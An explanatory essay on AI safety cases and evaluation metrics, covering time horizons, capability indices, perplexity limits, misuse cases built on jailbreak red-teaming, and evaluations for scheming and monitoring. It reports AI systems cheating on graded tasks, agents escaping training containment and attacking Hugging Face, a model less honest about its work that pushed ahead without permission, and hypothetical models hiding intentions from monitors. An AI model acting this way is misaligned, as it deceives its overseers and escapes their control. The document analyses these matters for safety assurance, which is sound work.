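The way an evaluator scores cheating can change the result. Suppose a model makes ten runs at long tasks, completing three honestly, cheating in four and failing three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent (three out of six) if she excludes the runs with cheating, and 70 per cent if she counts cheating as success. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is one half, so these choices can change it substantially.

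Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more. The last column below uses the curve above, with β set to 0.6 under every scoring rule for simplicity.

| METR's reading | Verdict at a 40-hour threshold | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Below: no extra safeguards | 25% |
| 71 hours | Above: extra safeguards | 62% |
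| Over 270 hours | Above: extra safeguards | over 84% |

A policy that doesn't specify how to score cheating leaves the decision to whoever writes the scoring rule. If that person has already seen the results, the threshold hardly constrains the company.

The lowest of the three readings suits a company that wants to know how much honest engineering a model can do, but a company making an inability argument should consider the higher ones. A model that cheats may also have been able to do the task properly, so scoring the run as a failure can hide an ability. Breaking into the marking program is itself a kind of hacking, though usually an easier kind than the task was meant to test. The company should repair the tasks so that the shortcut no longer works, and run the model again, before relying on 11.3 hours in an inability argument.

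Even the verdict from the lowest reading is less reassuring than it looks. With a 25 per cent chance of success on each attempt, an attacker who makes four independent attempts at a 40-hour task has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The weakness of the two higher readings is that they depend heavily on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape at lengths where METR has few tasks to check it.

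### Combined capability indices

A combined index merges the results of many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI publishes the best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It comes from a statistical model much like those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all three together from all the available scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

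This solves the ceiling problem, since harder benchmarks can measure models that max out the old ones. It also makes it easier to see whether progress is speeding up. But the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch added 50 to every C and every D, the expected scores would be the same, so an index value has meaning only in relation to other models. New benchmarks can also shift the estimates for old models, so a policy with an index threshold should name the edition of the index it uses.

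Averaging is the bigger difficulty for a safety case. Suppose a hacking benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model with an index of 140 should score about 27 per cent on it, and a model at 150 should score 50 per cent. Kestrel has an index of 140 but scores 50 per cent, like a model at 150, because its developer trained it heavily on security work. A company that requires safeguards only for models with an index of 145 or above would release Kestrel without them.

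An index can support a claim that a new model is no more capable in general than an older one, but it cannot show that the model lacks a particular dangerous skill. The index is still useful for deciding when to run the expensive tests. For example, a company might repeat its full set of dangerous-capability evaluations whenever the index rises by five points, and also whenever one benchmark score is far above what the index predicts.

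### Acceleration of AI research

Some thresholds concern how AI affects the pace of AI research. Their wording has changed more than that of most other thresholds, partly because nobody has found a good test for them.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. One can test for this by giving a model the tasks that such a researcher does, but models became too capable for most of these tests. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and its verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They estimated that the model raised productivity by between 30 and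 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

Anthropic's newer test is whether AI could compress two years of AI progress into one. In 2025 the company already had a threshold, above its entry-level one, for a comparable acceleration measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

The old wording describes a job and the new wording describes an outcome, so either can be met without the other. An AI system could do everything a junior researcher does without speeding up progress, because the laboratory was short of chips. A laboratory could also double its pace with ten thousand narrow agents, none of which could do a junior researcher's job.

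Written as a formula, the newer test is

A = progress in a year with AI's help / progress in the same year without it

and the threshold is A = 2. Nobody can observe the bottom half of the fraction, so a company has to work from indicators, and each of them can mislead.

Take productivity. A median estimate of 100 per cent means that staff think they get twice as much done, which sounds like A = 2. It isn't, because research has parts that AI may not speed up. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole becomes

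1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes on writing code and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. An AI system that writes code ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.8. Even instant code would only bring it to 2.

The amount of work agents do is easier to count. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports OpenAI's September 2026 figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the research labour it had without agents, or 1.3 times if an agent's day were worth a tenth as much. Neither figure measures progress, since some of that labour goes into ideas that fail or experiments nobody would have run before.

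A company could also track results, such as the slope of a capability index, but it would then have to work out what caused any change. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the company's base models improved much faster in 2026. (A base model has completed only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.) He attributes the faster improvement mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. If he is right, progress could double in speed while AI's contribution stayed well below Anthropic's threshold.

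A company needs to know how much of the research AI is doing if it fears that people will lose control of that research. If it fears instead that its safeguards will go out of date, it only needs to know how fast progress is overall. Kestrel's developer, for example, allowed for eight more solved tasks over six months. If progress doubled in speed, Kestrel could use up that margin in three months, whether people or AI did the research.

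OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has both kinds of wording. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The threshold for Critical is either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework treats the first as a leading indicator and the second as a lagging one. A company that waited for the second would learn months late that it had crossed the threshold.

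Pachocki thinks that AI might find much better pretraining methods before it has automated most research work, and that the usual debate about automation overlooks this possibility. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI gave its models open problems for more than a year before an upgraded model began solving them one after another. He considers a similar run of discoveries in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. This is partly why he wants the industry to watch the results of pretraining directly.

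### Perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i | all earlier tokens))

The part inside the outer brackets is the average loss per token, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A model that always narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicts every correct token with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

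Weak elicitation is much less of a concern with perplexity than with tests, because the evaluator only reads off probabilities and needs no prompts, tools or repeated attempts. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, before they turn the model into an agent.

But the figure depends on how a program called a tokenizer splits the text. If two models have the same total loss, 500 nats, on a text of 1,000 bytes (about 1,000 characters in plain English), then they give the whole text the same probability.

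| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.5 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Loss per byte | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |

Suppose a rule forbids training a model to a perplexity below 10 without special safeguards. Two models that predict the same text equally well can have different perplexities because their tokenizers differ, so one may cross the limit while the other does not. Regulators or companies can avoid this particular problem by setting the limit on loss per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

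The choice of test text is harder to fix. A model trained on a great deal of code will predict code well and medieval poetry badly. Two laboratories that test on different texts can't compare their results, even if they count bytes carefully.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common metric for the industry. He describes pretraining as the creation of a model's latent intelligence, which later training and prompting bring out. On this view, benchmarks go out of date every few years, but a measure of pretraining should stay informative. OpenAI has for years tracked its models' perplexity on held-out data, meaning text not used to train them. It published a series of these measurements going back to GPT-3.5, even though this reveals its progress to competitors.

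The post names these points on the scale. The perplexities in the third column assume natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
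| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki made the proposal because of the last row. He doesn't know what abilities will appear there, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and training, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to red-team safety cases for them, by the time anyone uses them.

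He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors of chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A second limit with its own milestone would follow, and so on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

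On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in the company's statement on human control. They call perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ and, like Pachocki, would use it together with other evaluations. Their first principle goes further than his post by calling for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

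Perplexity fits that principle poorly because OpenAI's series compares models with one another and includes no human score. A model's score of 0.70 on company code doesn't show how far it is ahead of a programmer, a virologist or a parliament. Any comparison with people would have to come entirely from the "other evaluations". Infocom, a Greek technology site that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that the statement doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments might play.

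### What the published numbers leave out

Pachocki himself lists four difficulties with perplexity. Laboratories use different test texts and different training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The third difficulty has already made perplexity misleading once. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In those years OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which drastically raised their abilities while barely changing their perplexity. A safety rule based on perplexity alone would have treated GPT-5.2 as roughly equivalent to a 2023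 model. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and Mowshowitz calls the drop in perplexity from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even for a perfect reader, so loss has a floor. Because that floor is unknown, it is hard to say how large any step is. If the floor is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 15 per cent. Pachocki expects that, near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Equal steps between limits could therefore allow increasingly large leaps in ability.

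The data are also open to doubt. The values were measured on OpenAI's internal code, and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. He gives this as an example of how the choice of text can mislead. Infocom reports that outsiders can't verify the values. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the test code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a score of 0.80 on a recent model would equal 0.76 on the old scale, and OpenAI would have made more progress since GPT-4 than the chart shows. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the held-out data set is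 small.

One comparison between companies already shows that two laboratories can use the same text. According to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons require considerable trust, because one laboratory has to share its private text or let the other run its model. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, welcomed OpenAI's initiative, though PYMNTS also reports his view that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

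GPT-5.6 Sol's base model has a log-perplexity of roughly 0.82, and the finished model has a time horizon somewhere between 11 hours and more than 270 hours. The log-perplexity figure is far more precise, but it doesn't help decide which of the three time horizon estimates to believe.

### Rival metrics

Independent researchers saw merit in perplexity despite these flaws. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric to track and to set limits on. A colleague, speaking personally, was unsure it was exactly right for pacing development but thought it much better than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips, and a limit on perplexity accounts for those gains, at least in pretraining, while a limit on computing power does not.

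*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't correlate cleanly with real-world risk and can't be used to predict what an agent will do with an API key. It proposes basing checkpoints on whether a model completes tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely in a sandbox. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate.

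O'Shei is right that perplexity can't support a claim about behaviour. But his own checkpoints have all the weaknesses of tests, including that models can recognise them, and they only cover dangers someone has thought of. Pachocki's argument is about dangers no one has thought of. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of the chart, no one predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and Pachocki says much the same. Perplexity therefore can't show that a given ability is absent, but it is fairly useful as a warning that old test results no longer apply to a model. A company could claim, for example, that its new base model predicts text no better than one it has studied for a year, so pretraining is less likely to have given it new abilities. It would still need evidence about everything it did to the model after pretraining.

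Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named a concrete metric, and he calls on the company to publish its own perplexity scores. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". A limit on the rate gives safety researchers time at every stage but never requires a stop, whereas OpenAI's limits would stop a developer at a fixed point until the milestone was met. Both approaches require a measure of progress. Infocom reports that Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a delay that requires no such measure.

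Mowshowitz would at first be content with scores that outsiders can compare only within one company's family of models. This seems a sensible start, since such scores would be enough to reveal a sudden acceleration at one company, but setting the same limit for all companies would require scores that can be compared between them.

### When the metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. On a leaderboard, developers want high scores and may train on the test. A safety threshold reverses the incentive, because a developer that has to stop at a limit, or pay for expensive safeguards beyond it, gains by making its model look less capable than it is.

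Pachocki's strongest argument for perplexity is that research teams have worked hard for years to improve it, and lower perplexity has kept bringing greater general intelligence. Most metrics stop tracking what they are meant to measure when people optimise them that hard. But these teams have only tried to lower perplexity. Nobody has had a reason to build a capable model with high perplexity, so we can't tell from this record how reliable the metric would be as a limit.

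Suppose models may not score below a log-perplexity of 0.70, and a developer's model reaches 0.69. If the developer adopts a tokenizer that produces 3 per cent fewer tokens, the score rises to 0.71 and the model is permitted again. If the test text is code, the developer can leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. The most tempting method is to stop pretraining at 0.71 and spend the rest of the computing budget on reinforcement learning, which could add a great deal of ability that perplexity doesn't measure. The limit would then change how developers build dangerous capabilities but would not delay those capabilities much.

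A developer can also hold down the other metrics. It can lower a success rate by writing harder tasks, a time horizon by scoring every doubtful run as cheating, and an index by leaving out the benchmarks on which its model does best. For research acceleration, it can ask its own staff, who may own shares in the company, whether the model could replace a junior colleague.

Some of these methods are easy to block. An agreement can specify loss per byte instead of per token, give the test text to an independent body that replaces it regularly, and decide how cheating will be scored before anyone runs the model. Moving effort from pretraining to later training is much harder to prevent, and only a second metric can detect it. That is presumably why OpenAI wants "other measurements" alongside perplexity.

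The agreement then has to specify what happens when two metrics conflict, which neither of OpenAI's posts does. Suppose a model is at 0.72 on a metric that must stay above 0.70, but has a time horizon of 71 hours against a limit of 40. If a developer must stop only when a model crosses both limits, it can continue as long as it keeps either metric within its limit. If crossing one limit is enough, this developer has to stop now, and the next developer has to keep both metrics within their limits. The second rule will halt some harmless models, but it is the only one that makes the second metric a check on the first.

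## Cases for models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out

When a second team gave Kestrel, the hypothetical model, more computing power and attempts, it solved 44 of 100 hacking tasks. Its developer can no longer claim that Kestrel would be harmless no matter who used it. To sell access, the developer has to argue that people who want to misuse Kestrel's abilities can't reach them, and that Kestrel won't misuse those abilities on its own.

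*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this a control safety case, as opposed to an inability case. Developers still need capability tests for it, but they use them to measure how much an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, and therefore how much effort getting past them must take, rather than to show that the model is safe. If the attacker might be the model itself, the tests show how capable an opponent the safeguards have to stop. Underestimating the model is still the dangerous mistake, because the developer would then prepare for a weaker opponent than it faces.

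### A misuse case step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a full argument for an AI assistant hosted on the developer's servers. The developer accepts that the assistant would give novices meaningful help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The argument's top claim is that the assistant with safeguards adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, T, which the developer can measure in deaths per year or in money.

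Three claims support this: the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known route, the safeguards and the company's procedures keep the risk from that route below T, and the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the company sells the assistant. Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim.

Here, a novice is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and an attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens questions and answers with classifiers, checks the identity of new customers, and bans those who keep making suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways of making a model answer requests it should refuse) and updates its safeguards against them every 24 hours.

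The developer then measures how long it takes to get past all this:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
3. The developer plots, for each red-teamer, the requests fulfilled against the time spent.
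4. It adds the time that account bans would cost, combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, instead of actually banning them, and adds time to their record. A second team measures how long a banned customer would need to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

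These measurements err on the side of overstating risk only if the red team is more capable than the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more competent than novices on average and have at least the same resources. The red-teamers should own no shares in the company, and the developer should pay them large sums for success. The developer also shouldn't train its safeguards on the team's queries, except through its normal updates, because the safeguards might then work better against the red team than against anyone else.

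### From hours of effort to expected harm

Suppose the red team needs a week to get twenty useful answers. Whether that is enough to discourage novices depends on how long they are willing to keep trying and how much the answers help them. Clymer and colleagues put these factors into what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

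The red team's result enters through p(t). If a novice makes Q requests per week, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r), then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Novices using the safeguarded model can get as far as those using an unprotected model, but it takes them longer, and some will give up first.

Suppose 20 novices a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause a billion dollars of damage, and Kestrel's developer has set T at $20 million a year. The red team finds that every week of useful work with Kestrel requires another week of evading its safeguards. A novice who gives up after 20 weeks therefore makes only as much progress as he would have made in 10 weeks with an unprotected Kestrel.

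| Gives up after | Novices | Chance of success without Kestrel | With unprotected Kestrel | With safeguarded Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 12 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20 weeks | 6 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 40 weeks | 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected damage per year | | $2.6 million | $82 million | $17.2 million |

With safeguards, Kestrel adds $14.6 million a year, which is below the limit. Without them, it would add $79.4 million.

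Now suppose the company builds a more capable successor and protects it in the same way. The red team finds that evading the safeguards still takes a week for every week of work. But a novice with the unprotected successor has a 0.05 per cent chance of success after 5 weeks, 0.5 per cent after 10 and 2 per cent after 20. The safeguarded successor therefore adds $73.4 million a year, about five times as much as Kestrel. So the company has to keep measuring the model's capabilities to know how good its safeguards need to be.

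The verdict also depends on numbers that no red team can check, such as the number of attempts, which comes from expert judgement. If 30 novices a year make an attempt instead of 20, safeguarded Kestrel adds $21.9 million and the company may not release it. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. A developer can choose cautious values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution causes false alarms and burdens companies needlessly.

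### Keeping the case true after release

Far more people look for jailbreaks once a model is released. One of them may publish a universal jailbreak, a simple method that makes the model answer almost any question as if it had no safeguards. The developer in the example therefore keeps its red team working after release and lets it search the internet and black markets for new methods. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

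A month may be fast enough because novices need time to use what they have found. Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and the risk took three months to pass the threshold. They chose the one-month period arbitrarily, and the three-month result depends on the values they put into the simulation. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, a month would be much too slow. They leave threats that fast as an open problem.

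The argument is also hard to make if a few answers are enough to do serious damage. Where there are many routes to harm, as in hacking, no set of requests can easily represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are particularly easy or close to legitimate work. They reason that someone who can't get even those answered probably can't get the others answered.

### When the adversary is the model

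The misuse case includes the claim that the assistant behaves in tests as it does with customers, because the red team's results hold only if it does. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that a model would not fake good behaviour in these tests. They thought it unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and language models did not seem able to keep up such a pretence through safety testing. Models have since become much better at recognising tests, so a developer would have to show again that a 2026 model could not keep up the pretence.

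*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) addresses this problem. A model is scheming when it hides its abilities or aims in order to pursue goals that its developer did not intend. The paper proposes three main arguments and treats evidence that the model is aligned as additional support.

| Argument | Claim about Kestrel |
|---|---|
| Scheming inability | It lacks the skills to scheme |
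| Harm inability | It could scheme, but could not cause serious harm that way |
| Harm control | It could try to cause harm, but the company's measures would stop it |
| Alignment (supporting) | It broadly shares its developer's aims and has no reason to scheme |

Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, built tests for the scheming inability argument. Five tests measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure situational awareness, or how well a model can reason about itself, its surroundings and its deployment to achieve something. None of the frontier models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

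A model could undermine this inference by failing on purpose, but to do so undetected it would have to recognise the test and hide its reasons, which takes much the same skills as the tests measure. A weak model therefore can't easily do this. A very capable schemer could, so a low score is much less reassuring when the model often recognises tests. Results from 2025 also give no assurance about Astra or other models from 2026, whose developers would have to run the tests again.

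Once a model passes some of the tests, its developer can use the scores to plan its defences. If Kestrel can hide an action from an automated monitor but not from a person who reads the full record, the developer has to assume in its harm control argument that Kestrel will get past the monitor. A red team then attacks the developer's safeguards using Kestrel, or a version of Kestrel instructed to defeat them. The red team has to be at least as good at subversion as Kestrel might be in real use, just as the red team in the misuse case had to be better than novices. This is harder to show than in the misuse case, because the developer cannot observe in advance how Kestrel will act in real use. Balesni and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet confidently meet many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

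### What OpenAI asks of a training run

Both kinds of case originally dealt mainly with whether to release a model. The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September apply to this stage. OpenAI wrote them after its own agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and they cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to later use by staff or customers.

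The first safeguard is alignment. During reinforcement learning, a model may earn rewards by cheating, which trains it to cheat. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check the training data for opportunities to cheat, and wants graders, the programs that score the model's work, to penalise cheating. Developers should also test the model's alignment, including under worst-case conditions. They should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if that rate crosses set thresholds.

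The graders should not see the model's chain of thought. A model that earned rewards for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to write it while doing something else. Monitors that read the chain of thought would then be of little use.

For containment, OpenAI recommends isolating the training environment and using versions of the model from the same run to search that environment for weaknesses. Live monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and the company should keep records that nobody can alter. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, a run should pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing training data or grading another model, so they can undo its effects.

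Several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto a run. The people in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing the remaining risks one by one, presumably because a list leaves out risks nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons.

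Most of OpenAI's items are good practices, and Buhl and colleagues do not accept good practices alone as a safety case. A company could build a safety case from them by claiming, for example, that no model in this run could damage an outside system before staff stopped it, and citing the containment tests, monitoring records and staff response times as evidence. Reviewers would then also have a specific claim to challenge.

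### From training to employees and customers

OpenAI's post of 18 November extends the approach to deployment and explains how the argument changes as a model moves out of research. During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and continually has its strongest models try to break out.

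Employees need to give a model more freedom than that. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that models in internal use can have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, particularly for models that bypass security restrictions or send data to unauthorised places. Access widens again when a model is released to outside customers, and alignment and system-level controls matter even more. The safety case then has to replace the claim that the model cannot get out with a claim that it won't try, or that something will stop it if it does. The evidence about the model's behaviour therefore needs to be strongest when the most people can use it.

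OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September on that kind of evidence, because the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. The newer model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The comparison was enough to show that alignment had got worse, but it could not have shown that GPT-6 Astra was aligned enough.

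OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The November post also describes a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

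| Part of the case | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Time from detection to an alert | 30 minutes (a target) |
| Time to clear a top-priority alert or pause | 30 minutes |
| Time to stop output after a command | 35 seconds |
| Computing power spent on monitoring | about 20 per cent of the computing it monitors |
| Time to acknowledge an alert before an automatic pause | none |
| Test awareness that blocks a run | none |
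| Alignment score needed to proceed | none |
| Share of unsafe actions that monitors must catch | none |
| Effort that containment must withstand | none |
| Remaining risk that the company accepts | none |

The reported figures cover speed and cost, but not the likelihood of a serious failure. A top-priority alert might take 30 minutes to arrive and staff might take another 30 to decide what to do, so an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first detected something. To rely on this response time in a safety case, OpenAI would have to show that a model needs more than an hour to do serious harm. The misuse case makes the same kind of comparison, between the month needed to respond and the three months before the risk passes its limit.

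### Monitorability as evidence

Monitoring can support a safety case only to the extent that unsafe behaviour is visible. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links OpenAI's choice of monitorability for the first capability threshold to the company's finding that more capable models are harder to monitor.

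Suppose Kestrel attempts something unauthorised in 100 of its million working sessions a year. The monitor catches 95 of these attempts and misses 5. An updated Kestrel makes just as many attempts but no longer writes down its intentions, so the monitor catches 60 and misses 40. Alerts fall by more than a third, and the company might conclude that Kestrel has become safer, although eight times as many attempts now go unnoticed.

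To tell the two explanations apart, the company has to know what share of unsafe actions its monitor catches. It can estimate this by instructing a version of Kestrel to take unsafe actions and counting how often the monitor catches them. But the estimate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of, and a model instructed to misbehave may do less to hide it than one pursuing its own goals.

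OpenAI has also tested its monitoring on a real case by replaying the records of the July attack through its expanded system, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the attack and knew what it had to catch.

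The better evidence comes from September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody had designed the system around that escape. But two detected escapes don't give a detection rate, because OpenAI can't count any it missed.

Monitorability also supports other claims in a case about behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research, as an outside assessor, will examine at OpenAI:

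- Nothing in training rewarded models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests and attacks by red teams fail to provoke such subversion.
- No model has tried it while OpenAI's staff were using it.
- If a model did try it, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the last claim is false, the second and third are much weaker. Finding no subversion in a year of internal use is reassuring only if the company would have noticed any that occurred.

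### How Anthropic argues in its Risk Reports

Anthropic's reports developed from a similar requirement. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its current Risk Reports cover all of its deployed models together, whereas OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case for each frontier training run.

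Two of the eight claims about misalignment in the August 2026 Risk Report roughly match arguments in Balesni and colleagues' scheme. The claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities is an inability argument, and the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed is about alignment.

The inability claim is likely to weaken as models improve, just as OpenAI's claims about Astra's hacking abilities did. A model with strong covert capabilities might also be good at hiding them from the tests. More of the argument would then depend on the model being aligned, and experience with earlier models helps show this only if the new model resembles them.

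The alignment claim covers only pervasive misalignment. Suppose a model works honestly on 9,999 tasks out of 10,000 and sabotages the other one. That misalignment may be severe, but it isn't pervasive, so the claim could be true even if the sabotage went unnoticed. Anthropic would need other evidence to rule out serious harm from such rare failures, such as evidence that its monitoring would catch them or that no single task gives a model enough access to do lasting damage.

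## Why developers change frameworks before baselines exist

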